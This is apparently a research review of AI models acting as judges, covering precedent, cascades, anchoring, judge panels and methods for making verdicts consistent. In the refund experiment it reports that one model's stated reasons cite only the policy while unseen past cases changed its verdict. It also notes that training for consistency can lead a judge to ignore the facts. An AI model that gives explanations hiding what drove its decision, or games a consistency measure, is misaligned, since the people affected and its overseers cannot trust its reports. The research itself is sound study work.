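The first two judges are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next judge starts afresh. The verdicts therefore settle on the wrong answer about 6% of the time (4 in 68), however many judges follow. If 21 judges had decided independently, their majority would be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

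Vermeule calls this the Burkean paradox, after Edmund Burke, who urged people to trust the wisdom of past generations over their own reason. The more past judges followed this advice, the less wisdom their decisions contain. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking* likewise finds that the theorem is of little use when judges expect their rulings to become precedents, but more useful when they don't, as in ordinary trial decisions.

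It is less clear how often cascades happen in real courts. Vermeule reports that the legal scholar Eric Talley thought them unlikely, but that other researchers have documented them. In markets, a little new information can break a cascade, because people know that the crowd's behaviour is based on very little information. Vermeule suspects that cascades last longer in courts. The US Supreme Court seldom takes up a question on which the lower courts all agree, and people who know this have little reason to challenge the consensus.

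A cascade is less likely if judges try to help later judges as well as decide the present case correctly, because they then report their own impressions. A judge could do this and still follow precedent by recording an independent view before looking at earlier verdicts. Repeated runs of one AI model would still not provide fully independent views, because they share the model's biases.

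## What happens when an AI judge is shown past decisions?

Past decisions often change an AI judge's verdict, but not always in the direction a lawyer would expect. Some models copy the verdicts of similar cases, even when those verdicts were wrong. Others don't copy the verdicts but still react to the facts of the past cases, becoming less likely to approve a borderline claim after reading about stronger ones. Telling a model to disregard past verdicts helps only partly. Formal models of precedent assume a judge who chooses whether to follow a past decision, and a language model doesn't fit that assumption well.

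### Separating the verdict from the facts

A past case consists of facts and a verdict, and either could influence the next decision. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of each separately. In their example, an Airbnb guest requested a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs when it saw only the policy and the request.

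The researchers wrote six near-copies of this request. Three are weak claims that the policy excludes: the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour, and the guests complained three weeks after leaving and had no evidence. The other three are strong claims that the policy covers: the host cancelled the day before, there was no hot water at all during a winter stay, and there was no running water. DeepSeek then decided the original request again, this time shown three of these cases alongside it.

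| Past cases shown | Verdicts recorded for them | Refunds granted |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 of 6 |
| Three weak claims | Refused | 0 of 6 |
| Three weak claims | Approved | 6 of 6 |
| Three weak claims | Not shown | 6 of 6 |
| Three strong claims | Not shown | 0 of 6 |

Changing the recorded verdicts on the weak claims from "refused" to "approved" reversed the outcome. When the model saw past cases without verdicts, it moved away from the result those cases deserved. It called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience when the past cases were about guests who had no water, but a missing amenity when the past case was about the guest with the crooked shower head. The paper's extracts from the model's reasons cite only the policy, so a guest who read them would not learn that other people's cases had changed the outcome.

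The full experiment used 65 requests under nine public policies, including Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time. With them, its approval rates were:

| Recorded verdicts | Beside three strong claims | Beside three weak claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Refused | 6.4% | 32.1% |

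Yao and colleagues define the label effect as the rise in approval when the verdicts on the same past cases change from "refused" to "approved". It was positive under all nine policies and averaged 39.1 points, with 33.6 beside the strong claims and 44.6 beside the weak ones. The effect of the facts, which is the difference between the two columns when the model sees no verdicts, was about 24 points in the opposite direction.

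In this experiment, mistakes in the record influenced approval far more than correct entries did. When the record was correct, the two effects nearly cancelled, with approval at 40.0% beside strong claims marked "approved" and 32.1% beside weak claims marked "refused". The effects reinforced each other when the record was wrong, and approval ranged from 6.4% to 76.7%.

Precedent sometimes requires this. Under the result model, a desk that has refunded a weaker claim than Ben's must refund Ben, while a refund for a stronger claim has no bearing on his. DeepSeek's verdicts roughly fit that pattern, although some of the strong claims won under a different clause of the policy and so weren't strictly comparable. But DeepSeek was instructed to apply the written criteria, and the instructions gave past decisions no authority.

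### Which models follow past verdicts

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude models and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of past cases, which changed only the facts that made the request a close call. The table gives both effects in percentage points for the first and second sets. A positive label effect means the model moved towards the recorded verdicts. A negative facts effect means the model approved the request less often when the past cases contained strong claims than when they contained weak ones.

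| Model | Label effect | Facts effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1, +51.9 | −23.8, −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4, −3.6 | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8, +2.3 | −12.8, −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1, −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

Four of the seven models (DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna) followed the recorded verdicts. For Opus and Terra, the label effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Sol, the largest GPT model, moved slightly away from the verdicts in the second set.

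A model may react to past verdicts even when their average effect is near zero, because opposite reactions can cancel out. In the second set, "approved" verdicts raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

The facts effect was negative in every Claude and GPT model, with both sets of cases. These results suggest that if a designer removed the verdicts from a case store so that the judge couldn't copy them, the facts alone would still influence close calls, by 13 to 41 points when the past cases all lean the same way.

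Instructions reduced DeepSeek's label effect without removing it. A warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome lowered it from 39.0 to 21.8 points. A direct order not to rely on past decisions lowered it only to 29.1. In a separate test with fictional policies, the label effect was 37.5 points when the model reasoned before answering and 55.1 when it did not.

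DeepSeek's label effect depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. This is roughly how a precedent system should work, since a ruling on late check-in shouldn't settle a complaint about hot water. But the facts effect shrank much less, from 30.3 points to 16.7, so the facts of a loosely related case still affected the outcome even though its verdict had little influence.

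The figures apply to an unusual group of requests, because Yao and colleagues kept only the 65 of 310 that DeepSeek approved in 25% to 75% of four runs. Requests that divide DeepSeek's verdicts may be easy for Opus, which makes comparisons between models less certain. Four runs are also a rough filter, and only 24 of the 65 requests stayed within that range in 34 further runs. The label effect was about as large on the other 41, so DeepSeek followed past verdicts even on requests where it otherwise leaned clearly one way.

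The researchers also wrote the requests and past cases themselves, with help from an AI assistant. A shop's real records would be messier, and few would differ from a new claim in only one or two details.

### Wrong verdicts in a case store

In the tests so far, the researchers chose which past cases the model saw. They also built a store of 780 past cases and used a keyword search to pick the three most similar to each request. When they reversed every verdict in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the reversed verdicts. The shift was still 15.6 points after they removed all near-copies of the request from the store.

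If a refund desk saves its new verdicts in the same store it searches for past decisions, a mistake could spread. A wrongful refund for Amira would make one for Ben more likely, and the search might then retrieve both for the next customer with a broken hinge. This would be a noisy version of the information cascade in the formal models. The experiment measured only the first step, though, and with every stored verdict reversed, so it doesn't show how much one wrong entry among many correct ones would matter.

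Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable shift towards the reversed verdicts. But a case store with only correct verdicts made them agree less often with people. On the 39 requests where three annotators had agreed on an answer, it lowered Opus's agreement with that answer by 19.7 percentage points and Sol's by 15.4, compared with showing no past cases. Without past cases, Sol had matched the annotators' answer 94.9% of the time.

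Reversing the recorded verdicts then raised Opus's agreement with the human annotators by 12.0 points, so it agreed with them more when shown false verdicts than when shown true ones. The sample was small, but the result suggests that accurate records aren't enough to make past cases helpful. The human answers are also open to dispute because the policy didn't directly settle most of these requests, so lower agreement with the three annotators doesn't prove that a model made more mistakes.

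DeepSeek's agreement with people rose by 20.5 points when the verdicts it saw on past cases matched the human answer to the new request, and fell by 18.6 points when they contradicted it. A shop can't ensure that the verdicts match unless it already knows the human answer.

### Why a strong case can hurt the next one

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts effect. The model may treat strong claims as examples of what the policy requires and identify what the new request lacks, which could be sensible reasoning. Or the strong claims may make the new request look worse by comparison, as a good essay can make the next one seem poor. This is a contrast effect, which is a bias. The researchers checked whether the facts effect differed between requests people would approve and those they would refuse. It was about 25 points in both groups, which doesn't settle which explanation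 is right.

Other studies have found that an AI judge's verdict depends on what it judged just before. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly. The asylum judges were likewise less likely to grant a claim just after granting one.

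Part of Gemini's gap comes from the makeup of the batches. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so a proposal that follows a rejected one is drawn from 29 others that are slightly stronger, on average, than the 29 left after an approved one. If the judge had a fixed verdict on each proposal, this alone would produce a gap of 1 in 29, or 3.4 points. The study's 95% interval for the gap is 3.9 to 8.9 points, so Gemini's previous verdict, or the proposal it concerned, probably does affect the next verdict, but perhaps by only a few points.

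Gemini moved away from its last verdict, whereas DeepSeek moved towards the verdicts on past cases. This difference may be due to how similar the cases were. The research proposals Gemini judged have little in common with one another. When DeepSeek was shown loosely related requests, it gave little weight to their verdicts but still reacted to their facts. If Gemini does the same, an accepted proposal affects its next decision mainly because the proposal was strong.

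*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how much the other items in a batch affect individual verdicts. Small open models judged 2,000 items in batches of 25, then judged them again after the items were shuffled into different batches. In two of the tasks, detecting harmful comments and grading short answers, the models changed 11% to 22% of their decisions. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than they changed after trivial edits, such as renaming the items. Somewhat larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

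Accuracy against human labels was almost the same whether the models judged items in batches or one at a time. A school that checked only average accuracy would miss that a pupil's mark could depend on whose answers were in the same batch. Xie and Alanwar edited the models' output partway through and found that both the earlier verdicts and the text of the neighbouring items contributed to this effect.

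Companies also judge many items in one long conversation to save money. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave twelve models yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals. The models answered each question either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers. The usual answer differed between the two conditions in 15.3% of comparisons (about 29% for code and 6% for meals). Some borderline answers would have changed on a plain rerun too. The shift was about twice as large when a model had been unsure to begin with, and five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty.

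The size of the shift is better established than its direction. The paper describes a drift towards "no", but the reported scores are negative, and under its formula a negative score after a run of "no" answers means fewer "no" answers. In a direct measurement on two of the models, "yes" also became more likely after every kind of history.

### An earlier verdict on the same case

Sometimes the past decision is about the same case the judge has to decide, as when Ben appeals and the desk's model can see the original refusal. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score acts as an anchor, pulling later scores towards it. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one version, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier failing score, which the researchers had picked at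 random.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when shown the earlier decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.7 points on average and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.4 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's results hardly changed.

GPT-4.1's reaction doesn't seem to have been ordinary anchoring. On one piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, and changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. The presence of a failing score, or of the other details that came with it, seems to have been enough to lower the average. Nothing the models were shown indicated that the earlier score was random. If an earlier reader really had failed the text, that would be some evidence against it, and a sensible judge might give it some weight.

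The result of the second experiment is harder to defend because the experiment measured mistakes. People had sorted 441 marketing messages into three categories, including compliant and prohibited, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. Showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's label nearly halved the share of these errors it corrected, from 21.6% to 11.3%.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then attached wrong labels to the other 219 messages. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167, or about 10%. A refund desk that shows its first verdict to the model hearing appeals could expect to correct fewer of its mistakes, and a wrong first verdict could sway a model that would otherwise have got the case right.

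A warning to disregard the old label worked fairly well on the messages. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without a wrong label, although seven verdicts still switched to the wrong label. But in a test on one of the scored texts, the same warning didn't reduce the drop, and asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. This test covered only one model and one text, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes the problem worse in general, and DeepSeek's label effect was smaller when it reasoned.

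### When past decisions made verdicts more accurate

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, report much better results from using precedents. One task was to predict whether moderators in three Reddit communities would keep or remove a comment. The other was to predict how toxic, on a scale from 1 to 5, two groups of people would find a social media post.

For each new case, software found the 15 most similar past cases. An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, marked these one at a time as relevant or not. The most common decision among the relevant cases became the verdict. In four of the five groups, this method was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate than having the same model apply written rules. In the fifth, AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, the gain was 10.6 points, which could be due to chance.

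Unwritten norms are one plausible reason why precedents helped here but not with the refund requests. Online moderators often enforce expectations that their published rules don't mention, and only their past decisions reveal these. In Yao and colleagues' refund policies, the written criteria were the only standard, and the annotators who supplied the human answers saw nothing else, so a past case could illustrate the criteria but couldn't add to them. If this explanation is right, precedents should help most where the written rules are least complete. Neither study tested this, because neither varied how complete the rules were.

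The two studies also used precedents differently. GPT-4 Turbo never gave its own verdict when it used past cases, so a strong case couldn't make the next one look weak. Chen and Zhang's experiment with people suggests that this may matter. Volunteers marked the relevant past cases and then gave their own verdicts, without having to follow those cases. In the same four groups, the most common decision among the marked cases was 16.0 to 23.3 points more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. The same volunteers' own verdicts, given after looking at the same precedents, were not significantly better than the rule-based ones.

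In AmItheAsshole, by contrast, the volunteers' own verdicts beat the rules by 20.0 points, and the binding method showed no significant gain. These human samples were small, and the result for the Coronavirus community rests on ten comments.

The definition of a correct answer also favoured precedent. In the Reddit task, a verdict counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done, and the precedents were other decisions by those moderators. Past decisions are a good guide to what the same people will do next, including any mistakes they make regularly. Matching the moderators' decisions is a reasonable goal for a community that wants consistent moderation, but it doesn't show that those decisions were fair.

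A vote among precedents would not have worked for Yao and colleagues' refund requests. Each request had as many near-copies that deserved approval as deserved refusal, so the outcome would have depended on which three the search happened to find. A vote may work better in ordinary cases, because the most similar past decisions often agree. Unwritten norms probably explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to say how much.

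### Precedent against sympathy

None of these experiments resembles a court, where lawyers argue about what a precedent means. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran came closer by repeating with an AI an experiment first run on 31 US federal judges. A military officer who had supported an army that attacked civilians was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

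The experiment had four versions. In two, the judges read a real precedent that supported the conviction, and in the other two, a precedent that supported reversing it. The officer was either remorseful and working for reconciliation after the war, or unrepentant and contemptuous of the court. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so the judges could disagree with it.

GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. It upheld 49 of 50 convictions when precedent supported them, and significantly fewer when precedent went against them. Whether the officer was sympathetic made no significant difference. The human judges showed the opposite pattern. Even when precedent supported the conviction, they upheld it only 40% of the time for the sympathetic officer and 100% of the time for the unsympathetic one. These percentages come from only about eight judges per version, but the effect of sympathy across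 the whole experiment was statistically significant.

Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Some newer models behaved more like the judges, in that sympathy affected their decisions.

In their later study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the simulated accident case, which 61 federal judges had already decided. An injured passenger was owed $750,000 for pain and similar losses, which Kansas law would cap at $250,000 but Nebraska law would not. Wyoming courts had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts had to apply the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute, which the experiment took to be the one where both parties lived.

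GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, though the law required it in 46%, which suggests that some were trying to get the passenger full compensation. South Dakota's standard may allow a different answer, so some of the judges' apparent errors could be legitimate. The experiment tested whether GPT-5 applies settled law, and did not vary the precedents separately from the rest of the law.

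Posner doesn't conclude that AI models would make better judges. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked whether anyone would want law students as judges, since they are as strict about rules as the models are. For close calls, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments on the tension between following a rule and doing justice. Precedents influenced the people but hardly changed the models' decisions. This may not conflict with *Judge AI*, even though both studies used GPT-4o. In the war-crimes appeal, the statute didn't say whether the help had to be specifically directed at the crimes, so the precedent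 supplied the answer. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, the models already followed the legal rule almost regardless of justice when told to apply the law, so a precedent that supported the rule could change little.

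## How far can AI judges be made consistent without precedent?

Several methods make AI judges more consistent without showing them past cases, but each addresses only some kinds of inconsistency. Voting across repeated runs removes variation between runs, while clearer rules reduce disagreement about what a policy means. With all of these methods, the judge still decides each case without seeing how it decided similar ones. Some methods also risk making the judge ignore the facts, since that is the easiest way to make it consistent.

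### Voting and swapping the order

Taking the majority of several runs makes verdicts steadier, although Yagubyan needed 11 runs when the answers were closely matched. It can also make them more accurate. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the consensus of three runs matched human labels better than the average single run. Switching off random sampling gives the same verdict every time with less computation, but it lowered accuracy.

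A vote only shows which verdict the judge gives most often. If that verdict is wrong, more votes make the outcome worse, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves.

Voting can make similar cases more likely to get different verdicts. Suppose the desk approves Amira's request on 60% of runs but Ben's on only 40%, because he wrote a shorter message. With one run each, they get different verdicts 52% of the time. If a majority of 11 runs decides each request, that rises to 63%, and with enough runs Amira is almost always approved and Ben almost always refused. If both requests had a 60% chance of approval, the 11-run vote would instead lower the rate of different verdicts from 48% to 37%. Voting therefore makes verdicts more consistent when the model is equally likely to approve both requests, but less consistent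 when an irrelevant detail puts their chances on opposite sides of 50%.

Yang and colleagues, who audited the Qwen3 and MiniMax upgrades, also measured how consistently a judge repeats its own errors. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between errors on repeated runs was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax, where 1 means identical errors every time. When a formula assumed independent errors, its predictions of the accuracy of votes across these runs were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation reduced the gap to less than one point.

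If the judge compares two answers in both orders and the desk records a tie whenever the verdicts conflict, neither answer gains from going first. Reruns in the same order can't remove that advantage. But ties are no use to a desk that must pay or refuse, and swapping doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because the longer answer is longer in both positions.

### Panels of different models

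If models from different companies have different quirks, a panel should cancel some of them out. How much it cancels depends on how often the members make the same mistakes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for its best member. On two related datasets, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Even when all nine models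 agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Some of those shared errors may be defensible, since the people often disagreed with each other too. But the panel was also worth only two judges on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

Stronger judges share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on RewardBench, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, because errors were about as correlated across companies as within one.

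Adding independent models to a panel is useful only if they are accurate enough. Adding five small open models to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench, however, the majority of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On a safety dataset, where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the strong models 68.0%.

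A panel can still protect a company that doesn't know which judge to trust. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five models compare nine chatbots, using 4,000 conversations in which a user had already voted for one of two answers. Users clearly preferred one chatbot in 23 of the pairings. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of these and agreed with users on only 7. Keeping only the conclusions that a judge from another company confirmed left 8, of which 7 agreed with users. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, gained nothing from confirming each other, because both agreed with users on the same 22 pairings and disagreed on the same one.

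Someone without the human votes can't tell the two situations apart from agreement alone. The votes are imperfect too, because they record what users liked, and users can like a wrong answer.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) suggests a cheaper approach: having several judges take turns, so that lenient and strict judges cancel out in the average. That suits a benchmark, where only the average matters. At a refund desk it would make decisions less consistent, because Amira and Ben would get different judges.

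### Scoring with probabilities

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when it compares them directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *TrustJudge* that much of this inconsistency comes from discarding information. The TrustJudge method keeps that information without retraining the model.

To score a single answer, TrustJudge takes four steps:

1. It asks the model for a score on a fine scale, such as 1 to 100, where the original scale was 1 to 5.
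2. It reads the probability that the model assigns to every possible score, where the usual method keeps only the one the model writes.
3. It rescales those probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each score by its probability, adds up the results, and converts the total back to the original scale.

Suppose a model grading on a five-point scale gives one essay a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another essay a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The usual method scores both essays 4, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

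To compare two answers, TrustJudge shows them in both orders and adds up the probabilities of each outcome. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning when it comes first, with 20% for B and 10% for a tie. When B comes first, A has 40%, B has 55% and a tie has 5%. The usual method sees two conflicting verdicts and declares a tie. TrustJudge adds 70 and 40 to get 110 for A, against 75 for B and 15 for a tie, so A wins. (A second version picks the verdict from whichever order gives the text that the model finds more predictable.)

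Wang and colleagues tested the method on questions from two chatbot benchmarks. The table shows how often a judge's scores conflicted with its comparisons, and how many groups of five answers contained a contradiction, such as a cycle.

| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons, before | After | Groups of five with a contradiction, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
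| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Much of the improvement comes from having fewer ties. Most of the original contradictions had the form "A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C", which a sensible teacher could also produce. TrustJudge's comparisons also matched the human-checked answers more often, by 1 to 7 points, so it wasn't just breaking ties at random. But that measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the human-checked answer has a winner, so it also rewards a judge for avoiding ties.

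Reasoning models could be harder to fix. A version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on 58.8% of pairs, and TrustJudge reduced that only to 49.3%. This result comes from one small model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its training in mathematics damaged its judging.

A refund desk could apply the idea by approving any request with more than a 50% chance of approval. That would remove the randomness of sampling a verdict, but similar requests at 51% and 49% would still get opposite answers. Any bias in the probabilities would also remain in their average.

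### Training a judge to be consistent

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, build consistency into the model itself. They trained judges of three sizes in three stages:

- **Following a scoring guide.** The model learns from worked examples that contain the guide, the reasoning and the verdict.
- **Ignoring irrelevant features.** The model sees pairs of judgments on the same material and learns to prefer the one that doesn't change with the order, length or formatting of the answers.
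- **Agreeing across formats.** The model earns a reward when its scores and its comparisons both fit the reference scores for the same answers.

The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, gave scores that agreed with its own comparisons 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from and less for the other models tested. About a third of cases were still inconsistent, on a benchmark that came from the same source as the training data. Accuracy improved more, with agreement with human labels on a separate test rising from 69.6% to 76.8%.

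In the last stage, FairJudge's reward depends on the reference scores, so consistency comes as a by-product of being right in both formats. A model rewarded only for agreeing with itself could score every answer 5 and call every comparison a tie, but FairJudge's reward would usually prevent this. However, the model also learns any biases in the reference scores, and the preferred judgments in the second stage came from a stronger AI judge, not from people.

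### Rewriting the rules

Some disagreement between judges comes from unclear policy. If a shop's policy covers "faulty" goods but doesn't say whether a snapped hinge is a fault, two careful judges can read it differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two remedies from law. Judges can follow fixed principles for reading a text, or an agency can replace a vague rule with a clearer one.

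The researchers took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as a rule that a response must show caution. They applied them to real chatbot conversations, with 5,000 set aside for the main tests. An AI judge had to decide whether each response complied. Their measure of disagreement is entropy. If a share p of the judges say yes, then

disagreement = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

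This is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five judges gives 0.72.

He et al. had five open models judge compliance with 56 rules, without guidance on how to read them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then gave all the models the same reading instruction, chosen from twelve, for the five most disputed rules. The twelve included sticking to the ordinary meaning of the words, following the rule's purpose, and treating anything missing from a list as deliberately left out.

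The instructions usually helped, but the best one depended on the rule. For a rule about recognising equality, the instruction about lists cut disagreement from 0.81 to 0.55. That instruction made no difference for the rule about caution, but an instruction to reconcile the rule's different parts cut disagreement there from 0.56 to 0.42. A few instructions slightly increased disagreement. Narrowing the range of permitted readings can do this, although He et al. argue that in principle it can't. Suppose eleven of the twelve readings lead to the same verdict. If judges may use only one of those eleven and the twelfth, an 11-to-1 split becomes an even one.

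For the second remedy, a small model rewrote five rules to reduce disagreement among the twelve readings, all of them applied by a single judge model. One method generated ten rewrites at a time and kept the best. The other trained the rewriter by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the original wording. Seven people then checked whether the meaning had changed. These are the best rewrites that most of them accepted, in shortened form:

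| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
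| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but the first row shows that a rule can become clearer by becoming easier to satisfy. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it breaks the original rule if read literally, but a reader who considers the rule's purpose would let it pass. It passes the new rule on any reading. That is probably an improvement for responses unrelated to torture, but a response that describes torture neutrally might now pass too.

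Without the penalty for straying, the rewritten rules could be absurd. One rewrite of the rule about long-term risks required every response to include an original "song or rhyme" that promotes good behaviour. The new rule is easy to apply consistently, because nearly any judge can tell whether a response contains a song, but it no longer serves its original purpose. The human reviewers rejected it. He et al. accept that low disagreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author wanted.

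### Detailed scoring guides and fixed versions

A scoring guide that fits the task also helps. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), adding questions to a benchmark with a single judge can raise its reliability only up to a limit, because the judge's biases for and against particular systems stay the same. On MT-Bench, replacing a generic guide with the benchmark's own instructions raised that limit from 0.62 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Adding a second judge can also improve reliability more than adding questions. Two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77.

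The wording and layout of a guide can still affect verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that moving an exception within a safety policy, without changing the policy's meaning, changed roughly 6% to 9% of verdicts. A company that uses one layout for all customers avoids differences between them caused by layout, but its choice of layout may still affect who wins.

Keeping the same model version prevents the changes that come with an upgrade, but it also preserves the old model's biases and works only while that version is available. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, while a customer of a commercial service depends on the supplier to keep offering it.

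When a company has to replace its judge, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends trying the new one on a fixed set of test cases first. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient overall, the company can adjust the scores. If it ranks the cases differently, no adjustment will restore the old ranking, and the company has to score everything again. If it can't tell good from bad, the company shouldn't use it. Rescoring is practical for a benchmark, but for a refund desk it would mean reopening old claims, including Amira's.

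### Consistency through insensitivity

A judge that rejects every case is perfectly consistent, so rewarding consistency alone can push a judge towards ignoring the facts. Voting doesn't create this pressure because it leaves the judge unchanged. Training and rule rewriting can create it, which is why FairJudge's reference scores and He and colleagues' human reviewers are important.

Ordinary AI judges seem to miss many changes that should affect their verdicts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on edits that should affect a verdict and edits that shouldn't. The judges correctly held steady on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but reacted to only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to 56.1% of the relevant edits. These figures depend partly on how large a change in score counts as a reaction. The study set that threshold separately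 for each judge so that the judge ignored at least 90% of irrelevant edits. A lower threshold would have counted reactions to more edits of both kinds.

Detailed scoring guides don't prevent the problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the evidence in medical answers so that the verdict on one line of the guide should have reversed too. The verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some edits or lines of the guide may have been unclear, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures.

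These studies show that a judge can be steady and inattentive at once. They don't show that making a judge more consistent makes it less attentive, since neither compared the same judge before and after such a remedy. FairJudge's better agreement with human labels is a little evidence against that. Four checks would help to settle it for a particular desk:

- **Edit both kinds of fact.** If the desk reacts about as often to irrelevant edits as to decisive ones, it isn't really using the facts.
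- **Change the policy.** Verdicts should follow. When the study of safety judges replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The same judges also reacted to the meaningless change in layout, so this check can't stand alone.
- **Count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.** *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends doing this for each line of a scoring guide. A desk that refuses everybody makes no wrong approvals, but it refuses every valid claim.
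- **Compare approval rates before and after a remedy.** If a clearer rule raises approvals from 60% to 95%, the shop has changed its policy, whether it meant to or not.

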